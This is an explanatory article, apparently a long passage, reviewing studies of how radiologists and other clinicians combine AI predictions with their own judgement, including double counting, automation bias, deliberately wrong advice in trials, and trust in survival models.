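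The combined estimate should be the AI's 80% if the AI has already picked up everything the radiologist saw, and the radiologist's 60% if the AI adds nothing. Depending on how much the two readings overlap, the same two figures can justify any estimate from 60% to 98%. Knowing the AI's accuracy doesn't settle which estimate is right, and radiologists aren't told how much the readings overlap.

The researchers estimated the weights from the readings of the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. A machine-learning program estimated how likely the panel was to confirm a finding, given the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. The researchers compared three versions of the formula, one in which radiologists ignored the overlap and two in which they allowed for it. The first fitted the radiologists' behaviour far better. Its estimates were b = 0.26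 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent.

With those weights, the radiologist in the example arrives at 78%. This is close to the 80% that would be right if the AI had seen everything, because giving the AI too little weight partly offsets counting the shared evidence twice.

The mistakes don't always cancel. If the radiologist again starts at 60% but the AI predicts 30%, the formula with the estimated weights gives 67%, which is higher than either opinion. The AI's 30% is three times the base rate, so on its own it is a reason for suspicion. But the radiologist has already seen whatever made the image suspicious, so the AI's lower figure ought to be mildly reassuring. The formula describes average behaviour, and a radiologist who saw 30% beside their own 60% might well reconsider. In the experiment, too,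 the radiologists' average probability rose when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered it.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse, provided that radiologists weigh their own reading correctly. A radiologist who underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the change is correct. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can push them too far or the wrong way. The researchers calculated that in 25% of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still move in the right direction without overshooting. In those cases, the AI's predictions brought radiologists 9.5 points closer to the panel. In the 22% where such a radiologist would move the wrong way, the predictions took them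 4.2 points further from the panel. In the rest, where they might overshoot, the predictions took them 3.2 points further away. Weighted by how common the cases were, these effects add up to almost zero.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists neglect the AI. People's stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities for this, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, so by this estimate the radiologists hardly neglected the AI. The version of the formula that ignores the overlap still fitted best, though every version fitted less well than before the correction.

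Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about both mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI made a recommendation without a percentage, and people still gave it too little weight relative to their own first assessment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI prediction can worsen decisions when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

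The overlap also matters for personal validation. A radiologist who sees the AI agree with a reading is likely to feel more confident in both. But a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung to both a person and a program, and their agreement is then very weak evidence that the lung has collapsed. Nurses can also put too much weight on agreement with CONCERN's red circle, and doctors on agreement with a sepsis score.

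### The radiologist or the AI, but seldom both

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own assessment, it may be better not to show them the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated, for each level of the AI's prediction, whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI would give the best result for the money. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, roughly what they had paid, and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed finding.

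When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions alone were closer to the panel's assessments than the assessments of radiologists who used it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did best without it. Under the resulting policy, the AI reads every X-ray first, decides the cases where it is confident, and passes most of the others to a radiologist without showing its prediction.

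Under the best policy for cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide nearly all cases if a missed finding cost less than $100. If a missed finding cost a great deal more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. This policy would save about $4.90 a patient compared with having radiologists read everything, and would bring decisions closer to the panel's. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best policy would instead give a growing share of cases to the radiologist and the AI together once a missed finding cost more than about $100. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that radiologists and the AI work separately unless radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence "can be corrected".

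The largest practical difficulty is that the calculation deals with one finding at a time. A confident AI prediction that the lungs have no cloudy area does not rule out a broken rib, and if a radiologist has to look for the rib anyway, the hospital saves much less than $4.90. The researchers say their approach suits cases where the treating doctor has a particular finding in mind. To clear a whole X-ray, the AI would have to be reliable on everything a radiologist might notice, including findings it was not trained to detect.

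Radiologists might also behave differently once they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases, since they would expect more disease in the rest. The researchers leave this question to later work. Such a change in behavior may not be a drawback. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Bondi and others, which found that people could do better when they knew that the AI had passed them a case but did not see its prediction.

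Gao and colleagues developed a method that learns from past cases when to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. The last step is attractive for radiology because a program that combines the radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's would avoid double counting. The method matched or outperformed existing policies in three settings, one of which used records of radiologists working with AI. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might respond strategically to such a system, for example by exaggerating their probabilities if they thought it gave them too little influence.

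Someone also has to be responsible when the AI reads an X-ray alone and misses a finding. Nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit, and the researchers leave liability out of their analysis. One of the family doctors in Singapore worried about responsibility too. If a hospital could find nobody to accept responsibility for the X-rays that the AI cleared, it would have to keep a radiologist on every case, whatever the result of the calculation.

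The radiologists might also have been willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's but reluctant to lower one, for fear of blame. The researchers tested an extreme form of this, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. This didn't fit the results, because the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a very low one.

### Training and feedback

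The experimental setting alone probably doesn't explain the result. The radiologists were reading old X-rays on an unfamiliar website, with no patient waiting, but they agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. The chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference.

The AI used in the experiment is a more serious limitation. CheXpert dates from 2019 and showed only a list of probabilities, without marking where on the image it had found something. Marks would let radiologists check whether the AI had found the same shadow they had already noticed, so they could avoid counting the same evidence twice. A more accurate AI would also change the policy, because it would give confident predictions in more cases.

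The radiologists also had little chance to learn. They saw 50 examples beforehand but got no feedback during the experiment on whether they or the AI had been right. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested feedback in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*. Eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, and biopsies provided the correct answers. They did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, because they overruled it too often. At least a month later, each received a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how often changing their minds had helped. They then read 100 scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

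The eight radiologists followed the AI more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also changed two things at once, so the radiologists may have followed the AI more because they saw its prediction first.

Feedback of this kind seems better suited to correcting radiologists who give the AI too little weight than those who count the same evidence twice. Radiologists who learn that the AI is more accurate have a reason to give it more weight, but they can't tell from the summary when its prediction adds anything to their own reading. Giving the AI more weight could even make double counting worse. In the earlier example, a radiologist who raised the AI's weight from a half to one would go from 90% to 98%, further from the 80% that is correct if the AI has seen everything. It might be more useful to show radiologists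 a series of X-rays that they had rated at 60%, together with the AI's predictions and the correct answers.

Chen and colleagues did find that a majority vote among radiologists who had each used the AI was more accurate than the AI alone. Several radiologists can correct one another's mistakes, though few hospitals can afford to have several people read every scan.

### Which radiologists benefited

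Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. If a hospital could tell in advance who would benefit, it could show the predictions only to those radiologists.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such signs in 140 of the participants and across 15 findings. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance from the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase.

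Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists benefited from the AI's predictions. More surprisingly, neither did their skill without the AI. In a simple analysis of the data, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra benefit from the AI, but Yu and colleagues show that this link is misleading. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some X-rays without the AI will probably do better on the same X-rays the next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, an unlucky radiologist therefore appears both less skilled and more helped by the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the link was no longer significant.

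Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, also measuring skill on separate patients, and reached a partly different answer. He counted each assessment as right or wrong, and compared each radiologist's average confidence with the share of answers they got right. Radiologists with lower accuracy gained more from the AI, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at judging when to follow the AI.

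This result is suggestive at best. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%, and lower accuracy is a statistically significant predictor only when the analysis also accounts for confidence. In a subsample of 140 radiologists similar to the one that Yu and colleagues used, neither link is significant. Accuracy is also a blunt measure here because, as with CONCERN's 97%, a high score is easy to reach. For 13 of the 15 findings, the panel judged the finding present in only about 4% of cases. Radiologists with low accuracy by this measure were probably, for the most part, reporting findings that the panel didn't see.

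The AI's accuracy mattered more than anything Yu and colleagues measured about the radiologists. When its prediction was within 20 points of the panel's figure, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error grew by 17 points. Giving the AI too little weight evidently does not protect a radiologist from a bad prediction. With the estimated weights and a base rate of 10%, a radiologist who correctly estimates a 5% chance of a finding would move to about 19% after seeing an AI prediction of 90%. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that AI can also mislead mammogram readers.

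Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. The radiologists already tended to overestimate the probability of a finding. On the two main findings, their average probability was 23%, while the panel judged the finding present in about 15% of cases. Predictions that were too low may have offset this tendency.

Nobody can yet predict which radiologists will benefit from the AI, so Yu and colleagues suggest testing each one with and without it on cases like the hospital's own. Radiologists who relied on their own impressions of whether it helps would have to notice a change of about one point in their average error, which seems impossible without a record of the answers.

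### Other scans and a working hospital

The average result doesn't hold for every kind of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. But Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, cite a review in which AI assistance raised radiologists' sensitivity by 12% and cut their reading time by 27%. The effect probably varies with the task, the software and how the software presents its results.

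Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists in one American health system had read for blood clots in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI at its sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and marks the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of these flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

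The radiologists in the experiment had given the AI too little weight, so the fall in rejections might mean that experience corrects this mistake. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that it could equally be automation bias, with radiologists gradually ceasing to question the flags. Whether 12% is a good rejection rate depends on how many flags are false. In a review the researchers cite, AI tools for this task had an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If we assume that 15% of scans showed a clot, almost half the flags from a tool with average accuracy would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 12% would be accepting many of them. A 12% rejection rate would be about right if the specificity were near 98%. The software in this hospital may be that good, but the researchers compared it mainly with the radiologists' reports, which cannot show who was right.

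Radiologists also still differed after five years, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the flags, while those who did so much less or much more often accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that some radiologists were ignoring the AI and others were checking it closely, two behaviors that acceptance rates alone would not distinguish.

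Later scans might have shown whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

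## Mammogram readers given wrong advice

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but their error grew sharply in the rare cases where its prediction was far wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for automation bias (accepting a machine's advice despite evidence against it). They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves.

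Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means almost certainly cancer. A rating of 4 or 5 normally leads to a biopsy. The suggested rating was always correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
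| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time. The least experienced were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to a needless biopsy.

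The experiment can't show how much harm wrong suggestions do in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that the ratings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. If a program were wrong about 5% of mammograms and inexperienced readers lost 60 points of accuracy on those, their overall accuracy would be only about three points lower than with perfect advice. But readers may be less watchful when errors are rare, which would make each error more harmful.

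The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 80% therefore includes any help from the correct suggestions, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. The difference between wrong advice and no advice is probably smaller than the fall from 80% to 20%.

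### Ten correct suggestions

The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a clinician's early success with a new tool on their own patients. A program that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time would do so about 60% of the time. A radiologist who concluded from the first ten suggestions that the system was good was therefore reasoning sensibly, but the researchers had arranged for those suggestions to be correct.

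Readers can also come to trust a program too much without anyone misleading them, because most cases are easy. Suppose nine in ten mammograms are easy, and a program is right about 99% of these but only 60% of the difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so there is about a 60% chance that the first ten suggestions a reader sees are all correct. The reader's trust would then be about right for easy mammograms, where help matters least, and much too high for difficult ones.

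Personal validation also assumes that clinicians' own assessments are independent of the model's output, which may not be true once a radiologist has seen a suggested rating. In this experiment, the inexperienced radiologists agreed with 80% of the correct suggestions. They gave the correct rating for only 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so they may have agreed with as many as 80% of those too, or fewer if some of them chose a third rating. An inexperienced reader who judged the system by how often it matched their own rating might have scored its correct and wrong suggestions about the same. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of the correct suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so their agreement was still some evidence that a suggestion was correct.

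Wrong advice from people can have the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether identical wrong advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared mammogram reading with and without Lunit, a commercial program. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the program's prompts, while cameras tracked their eyes. The cases included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, that the readers' median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program, which means a typical reader missed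 four or five more of them.

The readers also looked a little less at the mammograms with missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain so many misses. The readers may have seen the same shadows both times and taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Unlike a prompt, a missing prompt doesn't point to an area that the reader can check.

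The program's false alarms did not cause the same harm. On 14 cases without cancer that the program had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the program and 21% alone. The program marked three areas on one normal mammogram, but only two of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when using it, compared with six when reading alone. It scored the three areas at 35%, 35% and 10%, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested rating, so they had less opportunity to interpret the advice that way.

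The researchers had chosen cases on which the program often failed, and it was wrong on 28 of the 60. In ordinary screening, the benefits can outweigh the losses. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. The results of both studies could easily be true. If a program misses ten of every 100 cancers, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those ten means readers miss about three more. They still find more cancers overall if the program helps them find more than three extra among the other 90.

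According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support read mammograms more accurately, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention may explain how prompts help, but it could also lead radiologists to miss a cancer outside the flagged areas.

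### Recording one's own reading first

Radiologists can keep their judgement independent by writing it down before they see the model's suggestion. The hospital then has a record of every disagreement, even if the radiologist later accepts the suggestion, and can compare both assessments with the biopsy results.

There is little evidence on whether readers make better decisions when they give their own rating before seeing the program's. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten trainee radiologists in Romania to rate 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the trainees rated them again, this time seeing a program's output and their own first ratings. They changed 9.7% of the ratings. Measured against the agreed opinion of two experts, their sensitivity for ratings of 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%,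 with no noticeable rise in false alarms. But the trainees might have improved on a second reading anyway. Since no group saw the program's output first, the study can't show whether the order made a difference.

The eight radiologists in the prostate scan experiment worked in both orders and followed the AI more when they saw its prediction first, but the feedback they received in between may have been the reason. Still, someone who has committed to an answer may well be reluctant to give it up. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini distinguish between misuse of a second-opinion system, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. Recording one's own reading first probably reduces misuse and increases disuse. This trade-off is worthwhile if the program is often wrong, but not if it is much more accurate than the reader.

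The first reading is also useful only if the clinician can still read well without help. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall.

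Recording an opinion before seeing the model's prediction suits mammograms, which a radiologist examines anyway. It works less well for sepsis alerts. The Epic model updates its scores several times an hour, and a ward doctor can't write down an opinion of every patient that often. If nobody was worried about a patient, the doctor forms an opinion only because of the alert.

### Outcomes that contradict the advice

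Doctors who see their patients' outcomes can discover that the advice was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor dealt with 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The doctors were told that an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to a new drug, with half labelled highly sensitive and half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

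The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
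| Effective drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

The researchers defined the correct answer as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Some doctors may instead have given the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to their ratings for the highly sensitive group. But that would not explain why doctors rated the same drug about 20 points lower for the other group.

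In the first experiment, the doctors' choices hid the AI's mistake. They treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. On average, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second, so a doctor who only counted recoveries would think the AI had classified the patients well. To notice the mistake, the doctor would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group. The imaginary hospital that withheld ECMO from patients with a low predicted chance of survival made its model look right in much the same way.

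That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered. The doctors left about 19 of the less sensitive patients untreated and could see that most of them got better, but they still rated the drug as moderately effective. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study with members of the public.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an AI may be reasonable when one knows nothing about the disease or the drug. The participants described themselves as doctors on a survey website, and they weren't told in the instructions whether anyone had tested the AI. A warning that it was experimental might have made them pay more attention to the recoveries. On a real ward, doctors would know more about their patients, but they would wait longer for the outcomes and see them less clearly.

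In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave participants clearer feedback by telling them after each case whether the AI had been right. The 68 participants were 59 nurses and nine doctors from a paid online panel. Each read 21 short written cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The first four recommendations were correct, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall. Participants gained ten points for each correct decision to accept or reject a recommendation and lost ten for each mistake.

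Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Overall they made the right choice 66% of the time, better than the 52% they would have scored by rejecting everything. Before learning the answer, they rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, and their ratings were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations. On average, participants had some sense of which recommendations were wrong, but they often accepted them anyway. It isn't clear from these averages whether the people who doubted a recommendation were the same ones who accepted it.

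Each participant saw one of two sets of cases. In one, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the four correct recommendations and fell to 3.6 at the first wrong one. Participants gave that rating before they knew the recommendation was wrong, so trust probably fell because it looked implausible. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted it. Trust then drifted down over the remaining cases in one set but not in the other, although an AI that is wrong half the time should lose people's trust fairly quickly.

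Researchers who only ask people how much they trust an AI would miss this difference between trust and reliance. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through participants' own reports.

### Wrong answers from a language model

A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which may make the mistake harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half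 the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points.

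The course evidently did not protect these doctors, but Sánchez notes that the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without the AI, so it is unclear whether the faulty recommendations left doctors worse off than no advice would have, or only cancelled the benefit of the correct ones.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In their trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating, which the researchers calculated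 by averaging the output of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Qazi and colleagues gave both kinds of information to the same group, so they can't tell which one helped. The result may also overstate the benefit because the researchers planted the errors. Other language models have a good chance of spotting a mistake that a person put into ChatGPT's answer, but they may be less likely to spot one that ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes.

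### Accuracy overall and on similar cases

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared that kind of information with two others. Their 272 participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups received suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

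| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without an AI. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made almost no difference, which makes sense because the figure was the same for every case and couldn't help participants decide which suggestions to reject. The gains in the last two groups were small. People who saw the accuracy for similar cases got about one more answer right out of 40 than people who saw only the suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

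The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. When the accuracy was low, people who saw it had about 45% lower odds of following the wrong suggestion than people who saw only the suggestion. When it was high, their odds were almost twice those of people who saw only the suggestion. For people who saw the AI's confidence when it was high, the odds were almost three times as great, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

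The same four researchers and a colleague at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center applied the results to doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They write that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The original figures support this only weakly, and only in comparison with showing the AI's confidence. Compared with showing the suggestion alone, the information made people more likely to accept these confident mistakes. Strong and colleagues report that in 22 of the 53 medical studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI.

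A hospital could offer similar information by showing, beside a sepsis alert, how often earlier alerts on similar patients had been right. It would have to decide how narrowly to define "similar". If 16 of 20 earlier alerts on closely matched patients were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A broader group would include enough alerts for a precise estimate, but the estimate would be less relevant to the patient being treated.

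## Survival predictions in heart failure and cancer

A hospital can usually find out within days whether a patient who triggered a sepsis alert had sepsis. But if a model gives a patient an 80% chance of living another year, nobody can check the prediction until the year is over. By then the patient may be at another clinic, and the doctor may have forgotten the prediction.

Suppose a heart specialist sees 20 new patients in a year, and a model gives each an 80% chance of surviving twelve months when the true chance is 70%. The specialist needs two years to see all the outcomes. On average 14 patients will survive, not the 16 predicted. But there is about a 24% chance that at least 16 will survive, which would make the predictions look accurate or even too low.

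Researchers can test a model without waiting by using old records in which the outcomes are known. Hospitals sometimes start using a model without such a test. Epic, which makes the sepsis model, also supplies an index that predicts death within a year. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) tested the index on patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. Various medical centres were already using the index, but the researchers knew of no independent validation.

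### Doctors' own forecasts

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' survival predictions with a model's at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California. Whenever clinicians there ordered a new treatment for a patient with a metastatic solid tumour, they had to say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. Over 20 months, 57 doctors and 17 other clinicians gave 3,099 answers about 2,041 patients. The model, trained on the records of 28,484 earlier patients, made its own predictions, which the clinicians could not see.

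About 15% of the predictions concerned patients who died within three months. The clinicians had expected 30% of those deaths, and the researchers set the model's threshold so that it would identify the same share. At that threshold, 60% of the patients the model flagged died within three months, compared with 35% of those the clinicians expected to die.

The AUROCs, 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the clinicians, exaggerate the difference because the clinicians could answer only yes or no. If the model's output is also reduced to yes or no at its chosen threshold, its AUROC falls to about 0.63. The clinicians surely worried about some patients more than others, but the form didn't record how much.

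From the published percentages one can work out roughly how often patients died, depending on who had expected it.

| Who expected death within three months | Predictions | Share who died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician and model | about 85 | 69% |
| Model only | about 135 | 55% |
| Clinician only | about 320 | 25% |
| Neither | about 2,560 | 10% |

Patients died most often when the clinician and the model both predicted death. But a clinician who trusted the model only when it agreed with them would have dismissed about 135 warnings, more than half of which were correct. When the two disagreed, the model was usually better at predicting who would die.

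The model's advantage was largest for patients very close to death. When the researchers left out visits in the last 36 days of life, the clinicians' warnings were right about as often as the model's. A warning a month before death still matters but leaves little time to change plans. The differences for lung, genitourinary and rare cancers could also have been due to chance.

The clinicians were slow to change their minds. Of the 708 patients they assessed more than once as treatment changed, they revised their answer for 31, although the correct answer changed for 155. Even three-month forecasts gave each clinician little to learn from. The average clinician made 42 forecasts in the 20 months and predicted death in about five, of which two were correct.

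When doctors estimate survival in months, they tend to be too optimistic. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees*, a pilot study of a model for patients whose cancer had spread to the bones, ten doctors estimated an average survival of 7.9 months. After seeing the model's output, they lowered this to 6.9 months. The patients had lived an average of 5.9 months.

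### What people asked about a heart-pump calculator

Clinicians who can't wait for outcomes need another way to judge a survival model. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews about a calculator for patients with advanced heart failure who were considering a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that helps the heart move blood. The calculator would estimate survival and complications after the operation. The interviews took place in 2021 with 14 physicians, six nurse coordinators and 18 patients at six academic medical centres. All but one of the patients already had a pump. The calculator was still in early development, so the interviewees were describing what they thought they would do.

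Both groups cared most about accuracy. Some physicians would accept about 70%, while others wanted 90% or more, and some wanted higher accuracy for deciding whether to implant a pump than for managing complications afterwards. One wanted an AUROC of at least 0.70 to 0.75 before telling an individual patient what was going to happen. The AUROC is the wrong measure for that purpose, because an individual patient needs a well-calibrated prediction.

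Patients described the algorithm more simply, as right or wrong. Several doubted that any calculation could account for their own effort or for bad luck. One had gone two and a half years without trouble but pointed out that the pump's cable could be torn out the next day.

Physicians and patients both wanted to know where the data came from. One physician would accept only data on the HeartMate 3, the pump model they considered relevant. The same physician said that one-year survival at their clinic had risen from 75%, then the national average, to the low 90s after the team changed how it managed patients. A model trained on the national figures would have underestimated survival there. Researchers who use old records do not have to wait for outcomes, but those outcomes may reflect treatment the hospital no longer gives.

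Another physician raised the more serious problem that everyone in the available data had been judged suitable for a pump and had received one. The data therefore can't show how long similar patients live without a pump, and someone deciding whether to have the operation needs to compare survival with and without it. Doctors' own experience has much the same gap, because they never see what would have happened if a patient had chosen differently.

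Few interviewees minded not knowing how the algorithm did its calculations. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish "source explainability", which concerns the data behind a model, from "functional explainability", which concerns how the model processes them. Preferring source explainability makes sense when outcomes are years away, because a doctor can check today whether the training patients had the same device and similar illnesses. But a model trained on suitable patients can still predict badly, so this check can't replace validation.

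The physicians wanted more explanation when a prediction contradicted their own view. One said it would be "hard for me to go against my clinical gut decision" without seeing why the computer put the risk higher. Another wanted the model to use the variables that doctors rely on. This form of personal validation compares the model's inputs with the doctor's, so it would count against a model that had found a useful measurement doctors ignore.

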